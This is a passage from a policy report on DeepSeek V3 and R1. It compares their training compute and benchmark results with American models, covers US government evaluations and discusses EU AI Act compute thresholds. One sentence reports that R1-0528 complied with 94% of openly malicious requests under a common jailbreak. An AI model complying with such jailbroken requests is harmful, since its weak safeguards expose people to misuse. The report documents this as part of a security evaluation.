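Identifying the teacher has become harder since then. Lambert observes in *How distillation is used today* that the best openly released models are now strong enough to serve as teachers. A developer can run one on its own machines, so there may be no supplier with records of the exchanges like those Anthropic had for Claude.

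## How did V3 and R1 compare with models trained on more compute?

V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most tests, with about an eleventh of the training compute. It also came close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although OpenAI and Anthropic have not said how much compute they used to train those models. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's models were strongest at mathematics, short programming problems and exam questions. The US government later found them well behind the best American models on long software and hacking tasks.

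### Six models side by side

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to compare models from different companies on a common scale. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models tested on several of them, and a model scores higher if it does well on the harder ones.

The table gives index scores from Epoch AI's 2026 data. The last four columns are percentages from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which did not cover Llama 3 70B or GPT-4. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, MATH-500 has competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects.

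| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Index | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (Dec 2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | disclosed | 133.0 | 75.9 | 59.1 | 90.2 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3 70B (Apr 2024) | 7.9 × 10^24 | disclosed | 122.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Jul 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | disclosed | 129.0 | 73.3 | 51.1 | 73.8 | 24.5 |
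| GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | derived | 125.8 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | guessed | 128.8 | 72.6 | 49.9 | 74.6 | 38.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct 2024) | 2.7–3.6 × 10^25 | guessed | 134.3 | 78.0 | 65.0 | 78.3 | 50.8 |

"Disclosed" means that the developer published the model's size and the amount of training data. Epoch AI derived GPT-4's training compute from estimates of the chips used and how long they ran. It guessed the training compute of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from their benchmark scores. The Claude estimates are for the first version, from June 2024.

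The index scores have error ranges six to twelve points wide. V3's range is 129.4 to 139.0, so its lead over GPT-4o and its gap behind Claude are both too small to mean much.

### The Llama models

Llama 3.1 405B offers the cleanest comparison because Meta and DeepSeek both published the information needed to calculate training compute. In the V3 report, DeepSeek's chat model beat Meta's on 21 of 22 benchmarks and trailed by 0.1 points on the other.

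DeepSeek also compared V3's base model with Llama's, using the same software and settings. V3 led on 20 of the 31 benchmarks that measure correct answers and trailed on five. On the other six, the gap was at most 0.3 points, which DeepSeek counts as a tie. Some of V3's largest leads were on Chinese benchmarks, but it also led on 16 of the 24 other benchmarks. Llama's clearest wins were in reading comprehension, by 5.5 and 7.1 points.

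Another test measured how well the base models predict ordinary text, which is what scaling laws describe most directly. Llama needed 0.542 bits to encode each byte of text and V3 needed 0.548, so V3 was about 1% worse. This is good evidence that V3's efficiency was real, since a developer can't get this result just by preparing a model for exam questions.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimate an efficiency gain of about elevenfold. Their measure, compute-equivalent gain, is the compute an older method needs to reach a given level of performance divided by the compute a newer method needs to reach the same level. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours to train Llama and DeepSeek used 2.788 million to train V3, a ratio of about 11. The ratio in FLOP is 11.5. Sanderson and colleagues caution that the companies used different chips and that the measure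 ignores differences in training data. The estimate also assumes that the two models performed equally well. If V3 was the better model, Llama would have needed more compute to match it, and the true gain was larger.

But Llama 3.1 405B was an easy model to beat on efficiency, and other developers had also found ways to get its scores from much less compute. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, has the same index score with a fifth of the compute (7.8 × 10^24 FLOP). Microsoft's Phi-4, released two weeks before V3, scores 131.0 with 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP, a fortieth of Llama's total. Phi-4's result may also mean that the index gives a lot of credit for exam-style questions, where small models like it can do well.

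Epoch AI's compute figures for Llama 3 70B range from 6.3 to 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.9 to 2.4 times V3's total. Llama 3 70B scores more than ten points below V3 on the index, and the error ranges don't overlap. But it is eight months older than V3, so Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in the same month as V3, is a fairer comparison. Its training used 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and it scores 127.5, which is closer to V3's score but still lower.

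### GPT-4o, Claude and the frontier of late 2024

On the 22 benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, V3 beat GPT-4o on 20 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 16. Claude was clearly better at graduate-level science and at fixing bugs. GPT-4o did far better on factual questions, answering 38.2% of SimpleQA correctly, compared with 24.9% for V3. DeepSeek said this was because it had devoted more of V3's training to Chinese knowledge, and V3 beat both models on the Chinese version of the test.

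For its comparison, DeepSeek used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, although OpenAI had updated the model twice by the time V3 came out. Using the older version made little difference, since the November version scores only half a point higher on Epoch AI's index.

The compute figures for GPT-4o and Claude can't show that V3 was more efficient, because Epoch AI estimated them from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI drew a curve of score against compute for models whose compute it knew, then read off the compute that corresponded to GPT-4o's score. Its final estimate is the median across all the benchmarks. A model that scores well therefore gets a high compute estimate, even if its developer used better training methods rather than more compute.

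Epoch AI checked the method on models with known totals, and it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of the true 1.0 × 10^24. If the estimate for GPT-4o was also 4.6 times too high, that model would have taken about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is two and a half times V3's total and below the EU's threshold.

Other evidence suggests a larger gap. Epoch AI cites Dario Amodei's statement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", several times the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for V3. In a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used a range of 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o, or three to fifteen times V3's total. V3 probably matched these models with less compute, but how much less is uncertain.

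DeepSeek did not compare V3 with o1, the best model available, which OpenAI had released earlier in December 2024. o1's index score of 142.7 is almost ten points above V3's, and their error ranges do not overlap. DeepSeek had a reason to leave o1 out, since o1 is a reasoning model and V3 is not. But the AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models has no separate category for non-reasoning models, so by that standard V3 was close to the frontier but not at it.

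Epoch AI gives V3's March 2025 update the same training compute as the original and an index score of 137.1. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a month earlier as its largest model, scores 137.6. Epoch AI has published two estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute, 6.4 × 10^25 and 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, or 19 and 115 times V3's total. If the higher estimate is right, a model trained with a third of the compute set by the European threshold performed about as well as one above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

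### R1 and o1

DeepSeek published scores for both R1 and o1 on 11 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, o1 won six of them and R1 won five. Epoch AI expected o1 to be slightly better overall, because companies tend to publish results that favor their own models.

The index later supported this. R1 scores 139.7 and o1 scores 142.7, with overlapping error ranges. Epoch AI found that the best index score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a three-point gap equals about two and a half months of progress. R1 also scores about four points higher than o1-preview, which OpenAI had used to introduce its reasoning models four months earlier.

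Comparing R1 with o1 reveals little about training efficiency, because o1's training compute is unknown. Epoch AI did not estimate it from benchmarks, since a reasoning model can raise its scores by using more compute to answer. It thought o1 was likely built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and likely took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. If o1 was built on GPT-4o itself, the range of 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o would make o1's training compute roughly 3 to 14 times R1's, before counting any reinforcement learning.

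R1 and o1 may also have used different amounts of compute per answer. Epoch AI thought R1's chains of reasoning might be shorter on average than o1's, but was unsure. If they were, R1 needed less compute than o1 both to train and to run.

### The US government's tests

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: the original R1, its May 2025 update, R1-0528, and V3.1, a successor to V3. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI used 19 benchmarks, 13 for performance and the rest for matters such as security and censorship. Some were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and other agencies.

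TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that CAISI used downloaded copies of the models instead of the companies' online services. CAISI can't have done this with GPT-5 or Opus 4, because their weights aren't published.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a later report on another Chinese model, lists the scores on eight of the performance benchmarks, as percentages of tasks solved:

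| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CVE-Bench | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| Hacking | Cybench | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| Knowledge | MMMLU (several languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
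| Knowledge | GPQA | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |

The gaps are largest on the hacking and software benchmarks. These are agentic, which means that the model has to plan, use tools and react to the results over many steps. According to NIST's summary, the best American model solved over 20% more of these tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. That figure matches the software benchmark, where Opus 4 solved 22% more, but on the two hacking benchmarks the best American model solved over 80% more.

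The original R1 did especially badly on agentic tasks, solving a sixth of the problems in Cybench and a quarter of those in SWE-bench Verified. But it was at least four months older than every American model in the table, and CAISI did not test o1, so these results can't show whether R1 had matched o1 on these tasks in January 2025.

R1-0528 and Opus 4 make a fairer comparison, since DeepSeek and Anthropic released them within a week of each other. R1-0528 was better at science questions and both sets of mathematics problems, and almost equal on the two general exams. It trailed by 11 to 31 points on the agentic benchmarks. Their scores on Epoch AI's index are nearly the same, at 142.0 for R1-0528 and 143.1 for Opus 4. Those scores don't show how much better Opus 4 was at hacking and software tasks, which are among the abilities that most concern regulators.

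The results for gpt-oss, a model with published weights, help to separate the effect of compute from that of the developer's country. Epoch AI estimates that the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, close to its estimates of 4.0 × 10^24 for R1-0528 and 4.2 × 10^24 for V3.2, the successor to V3.1. V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks and lost on the two hacking ones. GPT-5, which took about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP by an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative, beat both on every benchmark in the table. V3.1 and gpt-oss, both trained on less than 10^25 FLOP, thus got broadly similar results, and the clearest gap was between them and GPT-5, which probably took over ten times as much compute.

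MeriTalk reported that three DeepSeek models had fallen behind four American ones "across almost every benchmark", but NIST had made that claim only about the best DeepSeek model and the best American one.

CAISI also compared the models' price and security. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results. In the security tests, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American reference models. These results reflect safeguards rather than ability, but safeguards affect how dangerous a model is, and training compute does not indicate how strong they are.

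### Objections to the government's tests

The evaluation had an openly political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to assess Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Hartford, who develops open models and so has a stake in their reputation, called the report "a political hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford objected that outsiders can't check private benchmarks, and that CAISI had left out comparable open models such as Llama and Mistral, as well as older American models that would have been just as easy to misuse.

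The objection that CAISI left out some models is partly valid for the security findings, because a comparison with Llama might have shown that weak safeguards are common in open models. The objection matters less for the capability findings, because CAISI included gpt-oss, and V3.1 mostly beat it.

Private benchmarks are hard to check, as Hartford argued, but they also prevent developers from training on the questions. The main finding doesn't depend on them, because CVE-Bench, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified are all public, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests on DeepSeek's published weights. Hartford accepted that the models did "slightly worse on certain benchmarks", which is fair for general knowledge but understates a gap of 30 points or more in hacking.

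How a tester sets up an agentic task also affects the score. For SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek used a framework called Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed series of steps instead of letting it decide what to do next. CAISI has acknowledged that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and limits on text length. V3's 42.0% in DeepSeek's report and V3.1's 54.8% in CAISI's table are therefore not directly comparable, and differences between models within one tester's table are more reliable.

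### How the choice of benchmarks matters

DeepSeek warned in the V3 report that developers tend to optimise for a fixed set of benchmarks, which can give a misleading impression of what a model can do. The benchmarks it chose suited V3 fairly well. Three of the 22 were competition mathematics, V3's best subject, and none tested hacking. Only three involved what DeepSeek called engineering tasks, and Claude scored highest on two of those.

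A later model shows how much the choice of benchmarks can matter. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) compares DeepSeek's published results for the model with CAISI's own. On DeepSeek's benchmarks, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were around two months old. On CAISI's, it was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly.

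CAISI found no evidence that DeepSeek had inflated its scores, and it got the same result when it repeated DeepSeek's test on GPQA Diamond. Their assessments differed because they measured different abilities. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, one point below Opus 4.6, and slightly beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks. On a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, it scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that is mostly hidden from developers, it scored 46%, compared with 63% for Opus 4.6.

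CAISI used a method from educational testing to combine the results. It estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together, and a model's chance of solving a task depends on the gap between the two. A 200-point lead over another model triples the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 had about three times the odds.

Epoch AI's index nearly matches CAISI's estimate of how far V4 Pro lags behind the leading models, with scores of 149.7 for V4 Pro and 150.0 for GPT-5. This agreement makes it less likely that political bias or an unusual choice of tests explains CAISI's result. Epoch AI also estimates that V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just under the EU's threshold.

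Leading models are now far ahead of V3 and R1. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scored 96% on GPQA Diamond and 81% on SWE-bench Verified, about 37 and 39 points above the scores DeepSeek reported for V3, and stronger models have come out since.

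## Why did V3 need so little compute for its capabilities?

V3 needed little compute mainly because it uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, only slightly more than V3's 14.8 trillion. Nearly all of the elevenfold difference in FLOP therefore comes from the number of active parameters, 405 billion for Llama and 37 billion for V3. Some other methods helped V3 learn more from the same amount of arithmetic, while others only made each operation cheaper, which does not help keep a model below a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

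### Getting more from each operation

Because a mixture-of-experts model uses only its active parameters for each token, V3 needed about an eighteenth of the compute of a dense model of the same total size. But that dense model would probably perform better, so the figure overstates the saving. Sanderson and colleagues cite two fairer comparisons, with dense models of equal ability. The Switch Transformer, an earlier mixture-of-experts model, trained about seven times faster than a dense model that used the same arithmetic per token. An earlier DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters matched Meta's dense Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute, a 2.5-fold saving.

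If this design gave V3 a similar advantage, other differences would have to explain a further factor of about 1.6 to 4.6 over Llama 3.1 405B. This estimate is rough because both measurements come from much smaller models.

Part of the remainder may come from how V3 chooses its experts. A router can end up sending most tokens to a few experts, so that the others learn little. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a different solution. Each expert has an adjustable number that the router adds to the expert's score when choosing which eight to use. After every training step, the software lowers the number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The number affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight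 their output gets. DeepSeek kept a very small penalty as a safeguard and found that models trained this way performed better than models that relied on the penalty alone.

DeepSeek trained V3 to predict two tokens at a time, which gives the model more to learn from at each position in the text and helped in DeepSeek's ablations. The extra prediction takes slightly more arithmetic, so it makes training more efficient only if the gain in ability outweighs the added compute.

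Better training data can make a model more capable without adding FLOP to the final training run. DeepSeek has not published V3's training data, so it is unclear how much this helped. Epoch AI suspected that better data and a better architecture both helped V3 beat Llama 3 70B.

Multi-head latent attention, another part of V3's design, mostly saves memory. When a model writes an answer, it stores two sets of numbers for every earlier token, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. V3 stores a compressed version from which it can reconstruct them. This takes 576 numbers per token in each layer, instead of the 32,768 that V3's full keys and values would take.

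The compression used in latent attention does not reduce arithmetic. According to Epoch AI, when V3 generates text, attention requires as much arithmetic as the parameters do at a context of about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 in Llama 3 70B. DeepSeek's experiments with V2 suggested that latent attention also produces better models than other ways of saving memory, though Epoch AI was unsure how much to trust those results. If they are correct, latent attention also contributed to V3's ability per FLOP.

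### Savings in cost alone

DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic and its work on communication between chips reduce the GPU-hours a training run takes, but not the number of operations. V3's layers are split across different groups of chips, and one group can be left waiting for another's results. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, shortens these waits.

| Method | Training FLOP | Ability per FLOP | Cost per FLOP |
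|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | much lower than for a dense model of the same size | higher | higher, because of communication |
| Adjusting the router to balance the experts | unchanged | higher, according to DeepSeek | lower if it keeps the chips evenly busy |
| Latent attention | little changed | possibly higher | lower mainly when generating text |
| Predicting two tokens | slightly higher | higher, according to DeepSeek | little changed |
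| Better data | unchanged | probably higher | unchanged |
| 8-bit arithmetic | unchanged | about the same | lower |
| DualPipe and faster communication | unchanged | unchanged | lower |

The methods in the last two rows could even push a developer over a training-compute threshold, because they let a company with a fixed budget perform more operations. They also helped DeepSeek save FLOP indirectly by making the mixture-of-experts design practical on H800s, which have slow links.

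### Compute at the moment of use

R1's long reasoning adds computation after training, whenever it answers a question. R1 performs two operations per active parameter to write one token, or 74 billion, plus those for attention. A direct answer of 200 tokens takes about 1.5 × 10^13 operations. Epoch AI gives 8,000 tokens as the typical length R1-Zero had reached by the end of training. If R1 reasons for that long, its answer takes about 1.2 × 10^15 operations, or 80 times as many. About three billion answers of that length would take as much computation as the 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP used to train R1.

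None of this counts towards a training threshold. Ansari compared EU, American and British rules and found that all of them ignore the compute used when a model runs. In Ansari's illustrative figures, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. Ansari adds that software can turn a modest model into a capable agent by giving it tools and a memory, and concludes that the idea that training compute determines capability is "empirically false at the frontier".

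R1 supports a weaker claim. It learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, and the EU counts the compute used for this as training compute. Developers used very little of it in January 2025 because the technique was new. Amodei wrote at the time that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on this stage was enough for huge gains, and that companies were rushing to spend hundreds of millions or billions on it. He called this a temporary "crossover point", at which several companies could build good reasoning models if they had a strong base model. As developers spend more on reinforcement learning, their training compute totals reflect more of the improvement.

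Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI show how much can change after pre-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published a curve of the prediction error of the company's models at the end of pre-training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical errors but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 on the same index, compared with 149 for o3. The test settings varied between models, so small differences mean little, but o3's twelve-point lead is harder to dismiss.

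### The case that V3 was on trend

In an essay published a week after R1, Amodei called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". AI companies regularly find improvements that achieve the same result with less compute. Most are small, saving perhaps a sixth of the compute, but some halve it and a few cut it to a tenth. Amodei guessed that together they divide the cost of a given level of ability by about four each year.

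By that reckoning, a model as capable as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost three to four times less to train by the end of 2024. Amodei considered V3 somewhat worse than those models, by about a factor of two in compute, so it could have cost eight times less than they did and still been on trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, so he concluded that DeepSeek's $5.6 million was on trend at best.

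The eightfold figure is a little high because it assumes a full year of progress, whereas Amodei also wrote that V3 was close to American models 7 to 10 months older. Over that time, a fourfold annual rate lowers costs by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, or 4.5 to 6.3 with the allowance for V3's weaker performance. If "a few $10M's" means $20 million to $40 million, V3 was 3.6 to 7.1 times cheaper. The argument still holds, but it depends on a guessed rate and a rival's judgment of V3's quality.

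Amodei's rate is for cost, which also falls as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates that training methods improve about threefold a year and that the price of computation falls 1.3-fold. Multiplying these gives 3.9, almost exactly Amodei's guess, but only the improvement in training methods reduces the FLOP needed.

Epoch AI reached a similar view of V3, estimating that DeepSeek's methods were about six months behind those of leading American companies in efficiency. If efficiency triples each year, six months of progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.7, so a leading American company could have trained a model like V3 with about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. V3's efficiency looked extraordinary partly because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept their compute totals secret, which left Meta's less efficient models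 as the main public comparison.

DeepSeek had already developed many of V3's methods during 2024. Press concluded that V3's design "does not somehow evade previous scaling laws". However, Press's formulas predict how much compute is needed to train a model of a given design, not how capable the model should be.

### The case that V3 broke the link

The claim that V3 broke the link between compute and capability became popular in a crude form, based on comparing the cost of one training run with whole companies' budgets. A better version is that more compute helps, but differences in method have become large enough to make total compute a poor guide to a model's capability.

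V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, V3 should have needed 1.6 times less compute to match Llama, or 2.1 times less if it improves sixfold. V3 used about eleven times less and was better on most tests. A regulator who knew only the two compute totals would have wrongly judged Llama the more capable model. R1 then greatly improved on V3's mathematics with about 1.5% more training compute.

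Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that export controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Sanderson and colleagues took V3 as a sign that models could keep improving even if computing power stopped growing. In their experiments with small language models, combining several methods that work at any scale gave results that would otherwise have taken up to 3.5 times as much compute.

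Brookings' argument and these experiments are consistent with compute still mattering. Amodei disputed that scarcity drove DeepSeek's innovations, since the company reportedly had about 50,000 chips, perhaps a third to a half as many as the major American companies. In the US government's tests, GPT-5, which probably used more than ten times the training compute, beat both V3.1 and OpenAI's own gpt-oss on every benchmark. The comparison with Llama shows that developers differ widely in efficiency at any given time, but it doesn't measure how fast the best methods improve.

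### What GPT-4's abilities should have cost by 2024

One can test the two views by asking how much compute an older model's abilities should have needed when V3 appeared. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. V3 followed 21 months, or 1.75 years, later. If improved methods divide the compute needed for a given ability by r each year, then by December 2024 GPT-4's abilities should have taken

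(2 × 10^25) ÷ r^1.75 FLOP

Estimates of r vary. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, which makes r about 1.68. Language models seem to have improved faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which is close to the threefold rate. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from many benchmarks, using the method behind Epoch AI's index, and estimated r at about six.

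| Yearly improvement (r) | Source | Reduction over 21 months | Compute for GPT-4's abilities in December 2024 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | Hernandez and Brown | 2.5-fold | 8.1 × 10^24 |
| 2 | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 3.4-fold | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| 3 | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 6.8-fold | 2.9 × 10^24 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 23-fold | 0.9 × 10^24 |

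V3 took about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the threefold rate predicts and almost four times what the sixfold rate predicts. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) called V3 a "GPT-4-level model". If V3 were exactly at GPT-4's level, its efficiency would have been ordinary at best.

But V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so it should have needed more compute than the table shows. Ho and colleagues' scores allow a rough correction. They score GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.97, and find that the best models' scores rise by about 0.55 points a year. V3 was roughly between GPT-4o and Claude, which puts it about four to eight months of progress ahead of GPT-4.

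That progress came from larger training runs as well as better methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in compute for the largest runs at about fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly improvement in methods, this gives a factor of 15 a year, or about 2.3 to 6.2 over four to eight months. V3's abilities should then have needed 7 to 18 × 10^24 FLOP in December 2024. With a sixfold yearly improvement in methods, the range is 2.5 to 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

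V3's training compute was within the range expected if methods improve sixfold a year, but two to five times below the range expected if they improve threefold.

The comparison with GPT-4 is uncertain because GPT-4's compute is an outside estimate, and GPT-4 may itself have been unusually efficient or inefficient for its time. With Llama 3.1 405B as the baseline instead, V3 looks like a sharp break. The sixfold estimate is probably based partly on V3 and similar models, and if so, it isn't an independent test. A single score also doesn't reflect V3's weakness at long software and hacking tasks. *GATE* cautions that treating better methods as extra compute leaves out many features of how methods improve. Overall, the evidence looks more like a very efficient model on a fast trend than a sudden break, but it doesn't show how much of V3's advantage was specific to DeepSeek.

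### What happens to a fixed threshold

V3 may be more troubling for a regulator if it was an ordinary result of steady progress than if it was an exception. The Commission could deal with a single exceptional model below the threshold by designating it, but steady progress would produce more models like V3 every year.

GPT-4's training compute was only about twice the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a developer could have matched GPT-4 with less than 10^25 FLOP by about November 2023. If it falls sixfold, the date is August 2023, and both dates are before the AI Act entered into force. At the threefold rate, a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 would be as capable as one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in March 2023, thirty times GPT-4's total. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which Epoch AI estimates took slightly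 less than 10^25 FLOP, is already about as capable as GPT-5. A fixed threshold therefore covers a shrinking share of the models with the abilities it was meant to cover.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold also covers a growing number of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028. The largest training runs keep growing because companies rarely use better methods to save money. Amodei argued that they spend the gains on training more capable models, which are worth so much to them. American companies with more chips can apply DeepSeek's published methods in larger runs.

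Some of these methods also work better in larger runs. Sanderson and colleagues put mixture-of-experts in this group and find that it mainly benefits models trained with more than about 10^23 FLOP. In their small experiments, methods of this type made models worse at the smaller of two sizes and had roughly no net effect at the larger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which mixture-of-experts cuts the compute needed by only a tenth at 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of four at 10^25. If real methods behave like this, a company with more compute gains more from V3's published methods than a small rival does. The leaders can then stay ahead even as the compute needed to reach last year's frontier falls.

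The frontier may require less compute than regulators expected. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, quoted Anthropic as saying that many had used "considerably less", and noted that the totals included reinforcement learning. A commenter in the thread pointed out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could be among those that used more. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but performs better on a range of benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

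Kaplan's statement implies that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses some of the most capable models, including ones from a company with plenty of chips. Anthropic may still have used far more compute for its frontier models than DeepSeek used for V3, since a total just under 10^26 FLOP would be about 29 times V3's. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion about the threshold on the day of Kaplan's statement, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported. McCandlish said that much recent progress had come from better algorithms, and that regulators should also look at what models can do and how far AI is speeding up research. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June 2026, although McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

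## How do the EU's rules classify DeepSeek's models, and has the Commission changed them?

V3 and R1 are general-purpose models under the AI Act. Their training compute, about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk, so the duties for models with systemic risk do not apply to them unless the Commission decides otherwise. In 2025 the Commission said that the threshold should change over time and cited DeepSeek as one reason. By early December 2026 it had apparently neither changed the threshold nor designated a model below it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, came within about 3% of the threshold by the standard approximation of training compute.

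### General-purpose, but without presumed systemic risk

The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. V3 meets this definition because it generates text and its training took about 34 times that much compute. The AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name, including by offering it for download, so it applies to DeepSeek even though the company is based in China. R1 qualifies in the same way.

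R1 would have had a different status if another company had built it from V3's published weights. That company would have taken on none of the Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models, even though R1 rivals OpenAI's o1. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For V3, a third is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. R1's additional training took perhaps 5 × 10^22 FLOP, about a twentieth of that threshold.

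### What the open-source exemption removes

Providers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence have fewer duties. The licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model, and the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model must be public. R1's MIT License fits that description. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a change of tier would affect DeepSeek more than a company that keeps its weights private:

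| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | exempt | required |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | exempt | required |
| Authorised representative in the EU (for foreign providers) | exempt | required |
| Copyright policy | required | required |
| Public summary of the training data | required | required |
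| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | not required | required |

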